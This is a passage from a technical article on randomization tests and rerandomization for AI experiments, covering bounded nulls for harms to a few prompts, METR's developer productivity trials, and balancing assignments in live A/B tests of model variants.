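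The simulations ran 5,000 experiments per setting, with a fifth of the units treated, three covariates, and a balance threshold that about one random assignment in five meets. With 1,000 units and only the average null true, a 5% randomization test rejected 7.0% of the time using the raw difference, 8.3% using the studentized difference, and 1.8% using the prepivoted one. With 50 units, the rates were 7.3%, 11.4%, and 3.7%. The large-sample p-value alone is less reliable in small experiments. With 50 units and a true sharp null, it led to rejection 11.0% of the time, while all three randomization tests stayed close to 5%.

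An analyst may not know that the developer redrew the split, or may lack the covariates she balanced. Zhao and Ding show that a test using all possible splits still controls the error for the average null in large samples, provided the statistic uses a robust standard error. In the difficulty example, ignoring the redrawing lowers the unadjusted studentized test's rejection rate from 34% to 3%. Zhao and Ding don't recommend ignoring it when the balance rule is known, because the test loses its exact guarantee for the sharp null.

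### Harm to a few prompts

An average can hide the result that matters most for safety, because a variant that complies less often overall may still have started to comply with a few requests that the control always refused. The hypothesis to test is then that no prompt got worse. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) calls this a bounded null, because it limits every effect on one side but otherwise lets the effects differ. The paper proves that a one-sided randomization test designed for the sharp null is also valid for the bounded null, at any sample size.

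To prove that the test is valid for the difference in means, let $Y(0)$ be the list of scores the control would give to every prompt. If no prompt got worse, the observed scores differ from $Y(0)$ only because some prompts in the variant's arm have lower compliance rates. Restoring those rates to their control values would raise the difference in means at least as much for the actual split as for any other split, since other splits may put some of those prompts in the control's arm. The p-value from the observed scores is therefore at least as large as the p-value from $Y(0)$, which is valid because the assignment distribution is known.

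The same theorem covers rank-sum statistics but not the studentized difference, which a single extremely high score can reduce. A developer therefore can't rely on one statistic to test both the average null and the bounded null.

Caughey and colleagues favour the Stephenson rank sum, a statistic that is sensitive to large effects on a few units. It counts the groups of $s$ prompts, from both arms together, in which the highest score is in the variant's arm. In the 1,000-prompt example, the variant's arm contains about 50 prompts with a score of 1, and no control prompt scores above 0.5. With $s = 10$, the variant has the highest score in about 40% of groups. Under the sharp null the expected share is 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so this test detects the harm almost every time, while a one-sided 5% test with the difference in means detects it less than a third of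 the time.

Rank statistics can also show how many prompts got worse. To test the claim that at most $m$ did, the analyst moves the $m$ highest scores in the variant's arm to the bottom of the ranking and recalculates the statistic. This allows for the worst case, in which those prompts account for all the harm. If the result is still significant, more than $m$ prompts got worse. The analyst can repeat this for every $m$ and for harms above any chosen size, and the confidence statements are all valid simultaneously without a correction for multiple testing.

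In the example, such a test with $s = 10$ would show with 95% confidence that at least about 35 prompts got worse. The true number is 500, but the method can only count harmed prompts in the variant's arm, and there are about 50 of those. With 500 prompts in each arm, the bound would rise to about 170.

Caughey and colleagues applied the method to 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who were not, treating exposure as if it were random. They concluded with 90% confidence that benzene would increase chromosome damage in at least 15 of the 40, and by more than 5 percentage points in at least 9 of them.

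These methods work only if the scores show the harm. If the developer ran each prompt once, both models would comply with about half their prompts, and the developer could not tell from the split data whether the variant had changed. Running both models repeatedly on every prompt would show directly which prompts the variant handles worse.

### Guarantees that need equally likely splits

The theorems differ in the assignment procedures they cover.

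| Statistic | Hypothesis | Assignment covered | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No prompt changed | Any known distribution | Any |
| Difference in means or rank sum, one-sided | No prompt got worse | Any known distribution | Any |
| Rank sum with the top $m$ scores moved down | At most $m$ prompts got worse | Plain random draw | Any |
| Studentized difference | Average effect is zero | Plain random draw | Large |
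| Adjusted estimate with robust standard error | Average effect is zero | Plain random draw, or redrawing with equally likely acceptable splits | Large |
| Prepivoted difference | Average effect is zero | Plain random draw, or redrawing with equally likely acceptable splits | Large |

The method for counting harmed prompts requires every reordering of the assignment to be equally likely. Redrawing until the split is balanced breaks this condition, even when all acceptable splits are equally likely, because it rules out unbalanced splits.

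The last two rows therefore leave out ordinary pair-switching and keeping the best of several draws, but rerunning either procedure still gives valid tests of the sharp and bounded nulls. For the average effect, a developer who kept the best of several draws can use Wang and Li's large-sample theory, which allows the numbers of draws and covariates to grow with the experiment.

### What an inverted test assumes

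An analyst can turn a randomization test into a confidence interval by testing many possible effects and keeping those that the test doesn't reject. To test an effect $\theta$, she subtracts $\theta$ from every score in the variant's arm and tests the sharp null on the adjusted data. Each test's hypothesis is that the model change shifts every prompt's score by exactly $\theta$, as in the shortcut of Zhu and Liu.

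If the effects vary across prompts, a confidence interval based on the raw difference can be far too narrow for the average effect. In the 1,000-prompt example with 100 prompts in the variant's arm, if the observed difference is 0.05, inverting the raw test gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.08, which excludes the true average of zero. Over many random splits, these 95% intervals contain the true average only about 51% of the time.

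Inverting the studentized test gives an interval of about −0.05 to 0.15, and such intervals contain the true average effect about 96% of the time. Wu and Ding prove that these intervals have at least the stated coverage in large samples when effects vary. If the effect is constant, this guarantee holds at any sample size. Zhao and Ding get a narrower interval with the same two guarantees by inverting the regression-adjusted test. In large samples, it is almost identical to the adjusted estimate plus or minus 1.96 robust standard errors, so the analyst can start her search for the endpoints there.

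The interval from the raw test is still meaningful when effects vary. Caughey and colleagues show that the lower limit from a one-sided test is a lower limit for the largest effect on any prompt. By the same argument, the upper limit is an upper limit for the smallest effect. An interval of 0.02 to 0.08 therefore means that the compliance rate rose by at least 0.02 on at least one prompt, and that on at least one prompt it rose by no more than 0.08 or fell. This interpretation holds however the effects vary and for any known assignment distribution, including pair-switching.

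## Software tasks randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI

Studies of AI assistance have to assign each task to one condition, because a programmer who has solved a task can't attempt it again as if it were new. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR study in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

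### The 2025 trial

The programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each listed bugs to fix and features to add, ideally taking two hours or less each, and forecast how long every task would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated fair coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. If it was, programmers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They chose the order of their tasks and recorded the time each one took.

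Of the completed tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. The coin flips also gave the AI arm slightly harder tasks, which the programmers had expected to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it inflates the raw comparison, in which tasks took 34% longer with AI. Dividing the ratio of actual times by the ratio of forecast times lowers the increase to about 22%.

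Becker and colleagues adjusted for the forecasts with the regression

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the task allowed AI, and $F_i$ is the forecast without AI. Taking logarithms turns percentage differences into additive ones, so the estimated change in time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. That gives the 19% slowdown, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Reading it as a ratio of average times requires the errors $\varepsilon_i$ to have the same distribution in both arms. If AI made times more variable, $e^{\beta}$ would compare typical times instead.

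The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. If the relationship is as strong on the log scale, adjusting for the forecasts improved precision as much as adding at least 50% more tasks. The width of the interval implies that, even after this adjustment, about a quarter of tasks took less than half or more than twice the time the regression predicted.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, used by programmers who knew their code very well. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that AI slowed most programmers, or that later models would slow the ones in the study.

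### Twenty-five tasks assigned in blocks

A footnote in the paper says that 25 early tasks were "randomized differently", and an appendix explains why. METR began with block randomization to increase statistical power, then switched to coin flips because the programmers' task lists were too small for blocks. The appendix doesn't say how large the blocks were or what the tasks in a block had in common. Without those 25 tasks, the slowdown is 20%.

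This check shows that the 25 tasks did not drive the estimate, but a randomization test would also need to know how METR assigned them. If the analyst knows both procedures, and they ran independently, the probability of a complete split is

$$\pi(z) = \pi_{\text{block}}(z_{\text{early}}) \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{221}.$$

For each reference split, she repeats the block draw for the 25 early tasks, flips a new coin for each of the other 221, and refits the regression.

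The analyst also has to replay what METR did to the data after the draw. Nobody had reviewed the code for 27 tasks by the end of the study, so METR filled in the time spent on revisions after review with the average for the task's arm, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. These averages change when tasks change arms. If she kept the original values of 15 and 9, the filled-in times would still reflect the real assignment in every reference split. If a programmer dropped a task that belonged to a block, she must redraw the whole block before leaving that task out, because its arm affected which arms the other tasks could get.

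If the block rule is lost, the analyst can leave the 25 early tasks in their actual arms and re-randomize only the other 221. This conditional test is valid because the later tasks were assigned by fair, independent coin flips, regardless of how the early ones were assigned. The early tasks can stay in the regression to help estimate $\delta$. Relying on 221 tasks instead of 246 raises the standard error by only about 5%.

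A test that treated all 246 assignments as independent coin flips would have no such guarantee. Suppose the early tasks had formed 12 pairs, with one task left over, and each pair had been split between the two arms. Independent coin flips would split all 12 pairs with probability 1 in 4,096. The total variation distance between paired assignment and independent flips would therefore exceed 0.999, making the bound on false rejections useless.

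The conditional test requires knowing which tasks were the 25. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, describes a teaching copy of the data that has no column for the block or the assignment method. The copy still allows a workaround, because halfway through the study METR began asking programmers to rate their familiarity with each task before its assignment. If METR had abandoned the blocks by then, every task with a rating was assigned by coin flip, and the analyst can redo the flips for those tasks alone. Using only half the tasks would raise the standard error by about 40%.

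### Redrawing within each programmer: a proposed design

METR did not rerandomize these tasks, but it could have used the forecasts to do so. One possible design is as follows.

1. Each programmer submits a list of tasks with a forecast of the time each would take without AI.
2. For each programmer separately, METR draws half the tasks at random for the AI arm. If the number is odd, a coin flip decides in advance which arm gets the extra task.
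3. METR compares the average log forecast in the two halves and redraws until the difference is below a threshold that about one draw in ten meets.
4. The randomization test repeats steps 2 and 3 for every programmer.

A randomization test can work with this design even when each programmer has a short list of tasks, because the draws for different programmers are independent and the numbers of possible splits multiply. A programmer with eight tasks has 70 equal splits, of which perhaps eight would be acceptable. Fifteen such programmers would give about 35 trillion combinations, far more than enough for the test.

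Balanced assignment would be only slightly more precise than regression. By Morgan and Rubin's formula, correcting for the forecasts afterwards increases the remaining variance by a fraction of about $M/n$. Judging by the p-value above, $M$ was about 1.2 in the actual split, so with 246 tasks the increase was about 0.5%. Arms of equal size, instead of 136 and 110, would lower the variance by another 1.1%. Together, these changes would reduce the standard error by less than 1%.

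Redrawing the assignment would help more with other comparisons. The raw and adjusted slowdowns would probably have been closer than 34% and 19%. Redrawing would also help with estimates for individual programmers, where chance imbalances are larger. One programmer completed nine tasks with AI allowed and two without. Dividing those 11 tasks six to five would have lowered the standard error of the difference between that programmer's two groups of tasks by about 22%, not counting any gain from balancing the forecasts.

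Some tasks arose only during the study. METR can balance only the tasks already on a list, so later ones need separate draws, and a batch of two tasks can be split equally in only two ways. METR could instead balance each new task against those already assigned. But a programmer who knew the earlier assignments could then often guess the next one, which is impossible with a fair coin, and might hold back a task that seemed likely to go to the arm without AI. The randomization test would also have to repeat the draws in the order the tasks arrived, and its null hypothesis would have to include that earlier assignments did not affect which tasks arrived later. This could be false, because a programmer who finishes sooner with AI might submit more tasks.

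### Missing programmers and tasks in the follow-up

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, and its results show how selection can undermine a randomized study. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) explains why METR no longer considered the design reliable. The experiment had data from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

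| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the follow-up suggests a modest speedup, although both intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to decline. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

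A balanced split cannot correct for withheld tasks, because both arms lack the same kinds of task. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI would halve the time for 40 of them and make no difference to the other 60, so it would save 20% of the total time. If the programmer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks that AI would speed up, the saving on the 70 submitted tasks is only about 7%. However well METR balances those 70 tasks, the experiment can only estimate the 7% saving. The randomization test remains valid, but it tests only the effect on the submitted tasks.

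The tasks that programmers did submit show some sign of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across all tasks in the follow-up. The estimate was 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, so the contrast may be exaggerated. A rough calculation that assumed half the tasks or programmers were missing gave a 20% speedup, but TFD notes that no calculation can truly correct for missing tasks.

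Outcomes that go missing after the assignment are a different problem, because they can make the arms unlike each other. In the follow-up, some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when the assignment forbade AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose AI has no effect and the split is balanced, with ten one-hour tasks and ten three-hour tasks in each arm. If a programmer abandons five of the long tasks in the arm without AI, the average time there falls from 2 hours to 1.67, and AI appears to make work take 20% longer. Adjusting for forecasts would fix this if the forecasts captured the difference in length, but not if programmers abandoned tasks that turned out harder than expected.

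The first trial had fewer unfinished tasks, seven without AI and six with it. Programmers dropped another 24, most often because the tasks were too hard. Among programmers who completed all the tasks they had kept, the slowdown was 21%. This is reassuring, but selecting programmers by whether they finished can itself introduce bias.

In the worst case, a few missing tasks can change the estimate substantially. If the seven unfinished tasks without AI had taken four times as long as the regression predicted, and the six with AI a quarter as long, the estimated slowdown would fall from 19% to about 3%. Nothing suggests that the tasks were this extreme, but balancing the original split would not have ruled it out.

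Researchers can prevent programmers from withholding tasks by choosing the task for them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which should make refusals less common. But the results come from a single task, and participants, not tasks, were randomized, so any balancing would have to use participants' characteristics, such as experience.

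### Sixteen coin flips and 320 model calls

When a model does all the work, nobody can withhold an unwelcome task, and the experimenter can fix the whole design in advance. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM ...*, Panossian (2026) tested whether the format of a written theory affects the equations a model derives from it. One format was ordinary prose, and the other used labelled instructions that specified what to hold fixed, what to change and which way the result should move. Panossian expected the labelled format to make the programs of two different models behave more alike.

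The experiment had 16 blocks of two slots each, and one fair random bit per block decided which slot got which format. Both slots in a block contained identical theoretical statements, so the content was already balanced and redrawing could not have improved it. After Panossian sealed the analysis plan with a timestamp, the bits came from a public source of random numbers run by NIST, the US standards agency, so anyone can verify the assignment.

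Each slot involved ten model calls, one for every combination of two models and five theories, for a total of 320. Panossian treats these calls as repeated measurements because only 16 bits were random. The exact test compares the observed result with the results under all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible assignments. Shuffling the formats separately within each of the 160 matching pairs of calls would instead use $2^{160}$ assignments, almost none of which the actual draw could have produced. This would make the p-values too small if calls in the same slot tend to give similar results. METR, by contrast, used a separate coin flip for each of the later 221 tasks.

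The experiment did not support the hypothesis. Only 19 of 108 preregistered checks passed. One score measured whether the two models' programs for the same theory resembled each other more than programs for different theories did. It had to reach 0.80 but stayed between 0.47 and 0.52, about what chance would give. One of the 20 main tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but with a rank-based version of the same measure, the effect was about a tenth as large and the p-value was 0.028, well above the corrected threshold of 0.0025.

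### What AI studies use instead of rerandomization

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, one for language-model evaluations since 2024 and one for trials of AI assistance since 2025, found no AI safety evaluation that used rerandomization. They found papers on the method itself, including the one by Lu and colleagues and *Langevin-Gradient Rerandomization* (2026), which proposes a faster way to balance many covariates. The searches did not cover the wider web or the news, so they can't rule out that a company or research group has used the method.

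Published AI experiments tend to use simpler methods. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) divided 60 reasoning problems into four stratified groups of 15, then rotated the groups between four kinds of task so that no human participant saw the same problem twice. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) used block randomization to form four groups of 50 people and checked their balance afterwards. The share of men ranged from 32% to 42% across the groups. Redrawing the assignment before the experiment began could have narrowed this gap.

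Some benchmarks randomize the wording of prompts instead of dividing items between models. *MERA Code* (2025), a programming benchmark, assigns each item one of several prompt wordings at random and keeps that wording fixed. Every model therefore sees the same prompts, so an unlucky draw can't give one model easier prompts than another. An unlucky draw could still distort a comparison between wordings, because one wording might be assigned to harder items.

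Rerandomization seems to be rare, but at least one recent experiment kept the kind of record it requires. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), a study of how language models coordinate, randomized the labels and the order of information in most of its prompts. The researchers later reconstructed every query from its random seed and confirmed that the assignments were uniform.

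## Dividing live deployment traffic between a variant and a control

A benchmark's prompts all exist before the split, but live requests arrive over days or weeks, so a developer has to assign some of them before she sees the rest. One user may send hundreds of requests with related outcomes. The variant also tends to get a small share of the traffic because it might be worse than the control. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* (2020) is a guide to A/B tests, online experiments that randomly divide users between two versions of a product. It describes starting a change on 1% of traffic and raising the share to 5% and then 10% as results come in.

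### Users, conversations and requests

The unit of assignment is whatever gets its own random draw. Assigning each request separately gives the most units, but one conversation could switch between models, and a user's next request depends on the last reply. Assigning whole conversations avoids this switching. Assigning whole users also lets the developer measure whether people come back the next day, but it requires a stable identifier for each user. Microsoft points out that people who clear their browser cookies may land in the other arm on their next visit.

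A randomization test must reassign the same units that the experiment assigned. Suppose four users send ten requests each, and the experiment randomly assigns two of the users to the variant. Two of the four users send only requests that fail under either model, and the other two send only requests that succeed under either model. If the variant happens to get both failing users, the correct one-sided p-value is 1/6, because only one of the six possible assignments gives a result this extreme. A test that shuffles the 40 requests separately gives a p-value of about seven in a trillion.

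The error is also large in less extreme cases. If each user sends 50 requests and the outcomes of any two requests from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of an arm's failure rate is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times what it would be if the requests were uncorrelated. A 5% test that shuffles requests then rejects a true null about 42% of the time, and adding more users doesn't lower that rate.

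An analyst who wants a standard error can add up the results for each user first. Suppose an arm has $k$ users, user $j$ sends $N_j$ requests, and $F_j$ of them fail. If $\bar N$ is the average number of requests and $r$ is the arm's overall failure rate, then in large samples

$$SE(r) = \frac{1}{\bar N}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j (F_j - rN_j)^2}{k(k-1)}}.$$

This applies the delta method, which Microsoft uses when it assigns whole organizations. The rate $r$ mostly reflects heavy users. Averaging each user's own failure rate instead would give every user equal weight.

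Business customers often expect all their staff to see the same product, so tests have to assign whole organizations instead of individual users. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* gives the example of 500,000 users in organizations of about 100, which leaves only 5,000 units to randomize. On real products, the smallest effect such tests could detect was at least ten times as large as in tests that assigned users separately. Microsoft tried pairing similar organizations and randomizing within pairs, but had to discard more than half the data. New organizations had no partner, and when one member of a pair didn't use the product during the test, the analysts had to drop the other.

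A few very large units can also unbalance the arms. *Study protocol of the ALMA-CKD trial* describes a test of software that helps doctors detect kidney disease, in which two of the four largest of 66 health centres go to each arm. The researchers combined the six ways of doing this with 10,000 random splits of the other 62 centres, then added a copy of each split with the arms swapped, for 120,000 in all. They discarded those in which the arms' average past testing rates differed by more than 3.7 percentage points. Because every remaining split has a swapped copy, drawing one at random gives each centre an equal chance of being in either arm.

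### Balancing users who arrive in batches

Zhou and colleagues introduced sequential rerandomization in 2018 for participants who enrol in groups. Zhu and Liu describe the procedure and add a faster version. A developer could use it for business customers who join a service each week:

1. Draw half of the first batch at random for the variant. Redraw until the Mahalanobis distance is at or below a threshold $a_1$, then start the test for that batch.
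2. When batch $k$ arrives, leave all earlier customers in their arms and draw half of the new batch for the variant.
3. Calculate the distance $M_k$ over all customers so far. If it is above $a_k$, redraw the new batch only.
4. Continue until the last batch.

Each threshold depends on the imbalance that earlier batches left behind. Let $n_k$ be the size of the new batch and $N_k$ the total number of customers so far. With equal arms and reasonably large batches,

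$$M_k \approx \frac{n_k}{N_k}\left\lVert \xi + \sqrt{\frac{N_{k-1}}{n_k}}\,u \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\xi$ is the new batch's own imbalance, a vector of independent standard normal variables, and $u$ is the earlier imbalance, with squared length $M_{k-1}$. A good draw is one in which $\xi$ cancels most of the second term. The squared length follows a non-central chi-square distribution, from which the developer can find the threshold that one draw in $s_k$ should meet.

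Most of the draws should go to the last batch, since an imbalance in an earlier batch can still be corrected later. For a planned total of 1,000 draws over five batches, Zhu and Liu set $s_k$, the allowance for batch $k$, to 10, 10, 29, 133 and 818. If a batch uses ten times its allowance without finding an acceptable split, the procedure takes the best one it has found.

The pair-switching version starts each batch with one random split and improves it by swapping new customers between the arms. Zhu and Liu used simulations to compare it with plain random draws and with redrawing. The simulations had batches of 20, ten covariates that explained half the variance in outcomes, and an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

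| Batches | Assignment within each batch | False rejections | Power | Seconds per 1,000 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plain random | 5.3% | 18% | 0.4 |
| 3 | Redrawing | 5.6% | 32% | 108.8 |
| 3 | Pair-switching | 5.0% | 33% | 16.6 |
| 5 | Plain random | 4.6% | 32% | 0.6 |
| 5 | Redrawing | 4.2% | 57% | 94.8 |
| 5 | Pair-switching | 4.3% | 57% | 18.4 |
| 10 | Plain random | 6.1% | 55% | 1.3 |
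| 10 | Redrawing | 5.7% | 83% | 86.5 |
| 10 | Pair-switching | 4.3% | 84% | 26.6 |

Both balancing methods raised power by at least half. Pair-switching saved less time with ten batches than with three because most of the ten needed few draws anyway.

Balancing real covariates can reduce variance much less. Zhu and Liu also divided the 507 patients of an addiction-treatment trial into 15 roughly monthly batches and balanced five covariates based on age and the time since last drug or alcohol use. This removed about 99.6% of the imbalance. But the covariates explained only 14% of the variance in outcomes, so the theory guarantees a 13.8% reduction in the variance of the estimated effect.

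The method can't handle people who arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer, such as chat users. *Fast Rerandomization via the BRAIN* (2023) adapts another fast search method to the same batch procedure, so it has the same limitation. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) instead keeps a fixed set of units and reassigns them in every period, using data from earlier periods. That could suit a company with a stable group of customers, if the model they used last week doesn't affect how they behave this week.

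### Replaying the batches in order

For the randomization test, each reference run starts from the first batch. It draws a new split, calculates the second batch's threshold from that run's imbalance, and continues through the last batch under the original limits on the number of draws. As with tasks that arise during a study, the null hypothesis must include the assumption that earlier assignments did not affect who arrived later or what they asked.

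Redrawing each batch independently would ignore the dependence between their assignments. Suppose two batches each contain an easy user and a hard user, and one user from each batch gets the variant. The second draw must balance the first, so the variant gets either the hard user and then the easy one, or the reverse, with equal probability. If the hard user in the first batch and the easy user in the second fail under either model, the variant gets both failures half the time. A test that redraws the batches independently treats four splits as equally likely and gives a p-value of 1/4 when the variant gets both failures, so at the 25% level it rejects a true null half the time.

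The developer can also redraw the assignments for only the later batches, as with METR's coin-flip tasks, but here the redraw starts from the imbalance that the earlier batches actually left.

### A separate coin for each user

Tossing a biased coin for each user requires no waiting and no record of earlier assignments. The probabilities can differ between users, for example 10% for free accounts and 1% for hospitals, as long as the developer records them. To run the randomization test, the analyst repeatedly tosses every coin again with its original probability. Branson and Bind prove that the analyst can also keep only the repetitions that put as many users in the variant's arm as the real assignment did. Because independent tosses don't balance covariates, the analyst has to adjust for those covariates.

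A simple comparison of failure rates can be misleading when users have different probabilities of being assigned to the variant. Suppose 10,000 new users arrive in each of two weeks, the variant gets 1% of them in the first week and 10% in the second, and the two models are equally good. Requests are harder in the second week, so the failure rate under either model rises from 10% to 20%. Most of the variant's users come from the second week, so its expected failure rate is about 19.1%, compared with 14.8% for the control.

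Weighting by assignment probability removes this bias. If user $i$ had probability $e_i$ of getting the variant, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left\{\frac{Z_iY_i}{e_i} - \frac{(1-Z_i)Y_i}{1-e_i}\right\}.$$

Each of the variant's first-week users counts as 100 users, and each of its second-week users counts as ten. With these weights, both arms have an expected failure rate of 15%.

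Returning users complicate the replay. If they keep their arm as the variant's share rises, the platform in effect gives each user a fixed random number between 0 and 1 and sends everyone whose number is below the current share to the variant. Each reference run must then draw one number per user and reuse it every week.

### Four users, one of whom gets the variant

When the arms are equal in size, swapping the arms of any acceptable split gives another acceptable split, so the difference in means is unbiased. This argument fails when the variant gets a small share of users. Suppose four users have difficulties 1, 2, 3 and 10, one of them gets the variant, and the developer accepts a split if the arms' average difficulties differ by at most 3. Only the users with difficulties 2 and 3 can then get the variant, so across the accepted splits the average difficulty is 2.5 for the variant and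 4.5 for the control.

| User who gets the variant | Average difficulty of the other three | Difference in means | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −4.00 | No |
| 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.33 | −1.33 | Yes |
| 10 | 2.00 | 8.00 | No |

Only the users with difficulties 2 and 3 can get the variant, each with probability 1/2. If every user's outcome equals their difficulty and the variant has no effect, the difference in means averages −2, so the estimate is biased. The matched randomization test is still valid because it compares the actual split with the two splits that could have occurred, but its one-sided p-value can only be 1/2 or 1. The hardest user, who may matter most for safety, never gets the variant.

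The four-user example shows that the estimate can be biased when the arms differ in size, even if all acceptable splits are equally likely. Lu and colleagues write that equally likely splits are enough to make it unbiased. Under the theory of Li, Ding and Rubin, which allows arms of different sizes, the bias becomes negligible in large samples. It is most serious when there are few units and one is very different from the rest.

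Weighting can't correct the bias in the example, because the users with difficulties 1 and 10 are never assigned to the variant and no weight can replace their missing outcomes. The true average outcome under the variant is 4, but dividing each observed outcome by the probability of observing it gives an estimate that averages (2 + 3)/4 = 1.25. The developer can still get an unbiased estimate for the other two users by comparing them only with each other, since the difference is then −1 or +1 with equal probability.

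To give every user a chance of getting the variant, the developer could use a plain random draw 10% of the time and the balance rule otherwise. Users 1 and 10 would each have a 2.5% chance of getting the variant, and the other two would each have a 47.5% chance. The weighted estimate of the variant's average would then be unbiased, but it would be between 1 and 2 in most experiments and 100 whenever user 10 got the variant. Before a real test, she should run the assignment procedure thousands of times and check how often each user is assigned to each arm.

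### Intervals for weighted estimates

*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (Li and Zhao, 2026) proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased if every user has a positive chance of each arm when assigned. The probabilities may depend on earlier users' covariates, assignments and outcomes. The paper also gives large-sample intervals for the average effect after sequential rerandomization, which Zhou and colleagues had not provided.

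Li and Zhao simulated 200 batches of eight people. They assigned each batch by drawing at random from the seven best-balanced of the 70 equal splits. If someone had the same arm in all seven, they added the next-best splits one at a time until everyone could get either arm. The weighted estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.077, compared with 0.262 for the difference in means after a plain draw, and its 95% intervals had 94.8% coverage. But the single covariate explained about 96% of the variance in outcomes, so most live tests would gain much less.

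Very small probabilities make the intervals unreliable. In another simulation, 200 users arrived one at a time, and after the first 50 the procedure increasingly favoured the arm with the higher average so far. The true effect was about 100.

| Chance of the less favoured arm for the last user | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9% | 96 |
| 7% | 94.5% | 127 |
| 2.5% | 88.6% | 186 |
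| 0.8% | 75.4% | 263 |

For bounded outcomes, one of Li and Zhao's conditions for normal-based intervals is that the smallest assignment probability be much larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of users. An experiment that sends 1% of traffic to the variant would therefore need far more than 10,000 users across both arms. A randomization test of the sharp null has no such minimum sample size.

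### Minimization with unequal arms

Minimization puts each new person in the arm that keeps the groups most alike. Proschan, Brittain and Kammerman (2011) showed in *Minimize the use of minimization with unequal allocation* that unequal arms undermine its supporters' earlier argument that a matching randomization test was available but usually unnecessary, because an ordinary test gives nearly the same answer.

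Madurasinghe (2017), in *Sequence balance minimisation*, explains an example in which two of every three patients should get the treatment and each assignment after the first minimizes imbalance. If the first patient gets the treatment, which happens with probability 2/3, the second gets the control and the third the treatment. If the first gets the control, the second and third both get the treatment, so the third patient always gets it. Suppose the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in order of arrival and the treatment has no effect. The difference in means is then 0 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the expected difference is 0.5. The reference distribution of a matched test isn't centred on zero either, which is why the test remains valid when the estimate is biased.

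Adding chance to each assignment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Dynamic randomization and a randomization model for clinical trials data*, Kaiser (2012) calculates each patient's probability of treatment under a biased coin that aims for the same two-to-one ratio. The probabilities are 67%, 74%, 47%, 67% and 76% for the first five patients, and 78% for the twentieth. Kaiser also cites a trial from a 2008 drug advisory committee meeting in which the ordinary analysis gave p-values of 0.035 and 0.046 for two outcomes, while the randomization test gave 0.06 and 0.15.

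Kaiser's remedy is to randomize users among several equal arms and then merge some of them. For a 10% share, the developer would balance ten equal arms, choose one at random for the variant and combine the other nine into the control. Every user then has exactly a 10% chance of getting the variant. This also works when the developer redraws the assignment until it meets a balance threshold. In the four-user example, each arm would contain one user, which removes the bias but makes every possible assignment equally balanced, so balancing can't improve on simple randomization.

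### Searching for a balanced seed

Microsoft uses a form of rerandomization for live traffic. A hash function turns each user's identifier and a seed into a number that determines the user's arm. Before a test starts, a tool called SeedFinder tries a few hundred seeds on past data and picks one that makes the arms look alike. Chance differences between arms are a practical problem for the company. In one test, a change to how the Edge browser stored data appeared to reduce engagement, with a p-value of 0.01, even though users should not have noticed the change.

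The benefit of the search depends on how it scores seeds. The 2020 guide describes choosing the seed with the fewest statistically significant differences in past metrics. With 20 unrelated metrics tested at the 5% level, about 36% of seeds would show no significant differences, so about 70 of 200 seeds would tie for the best score. A random choice among them would remove only about 24% of the imbalance in each metric. Choosing the seed with the smallest Mahalanobis distance would remove about 65%.

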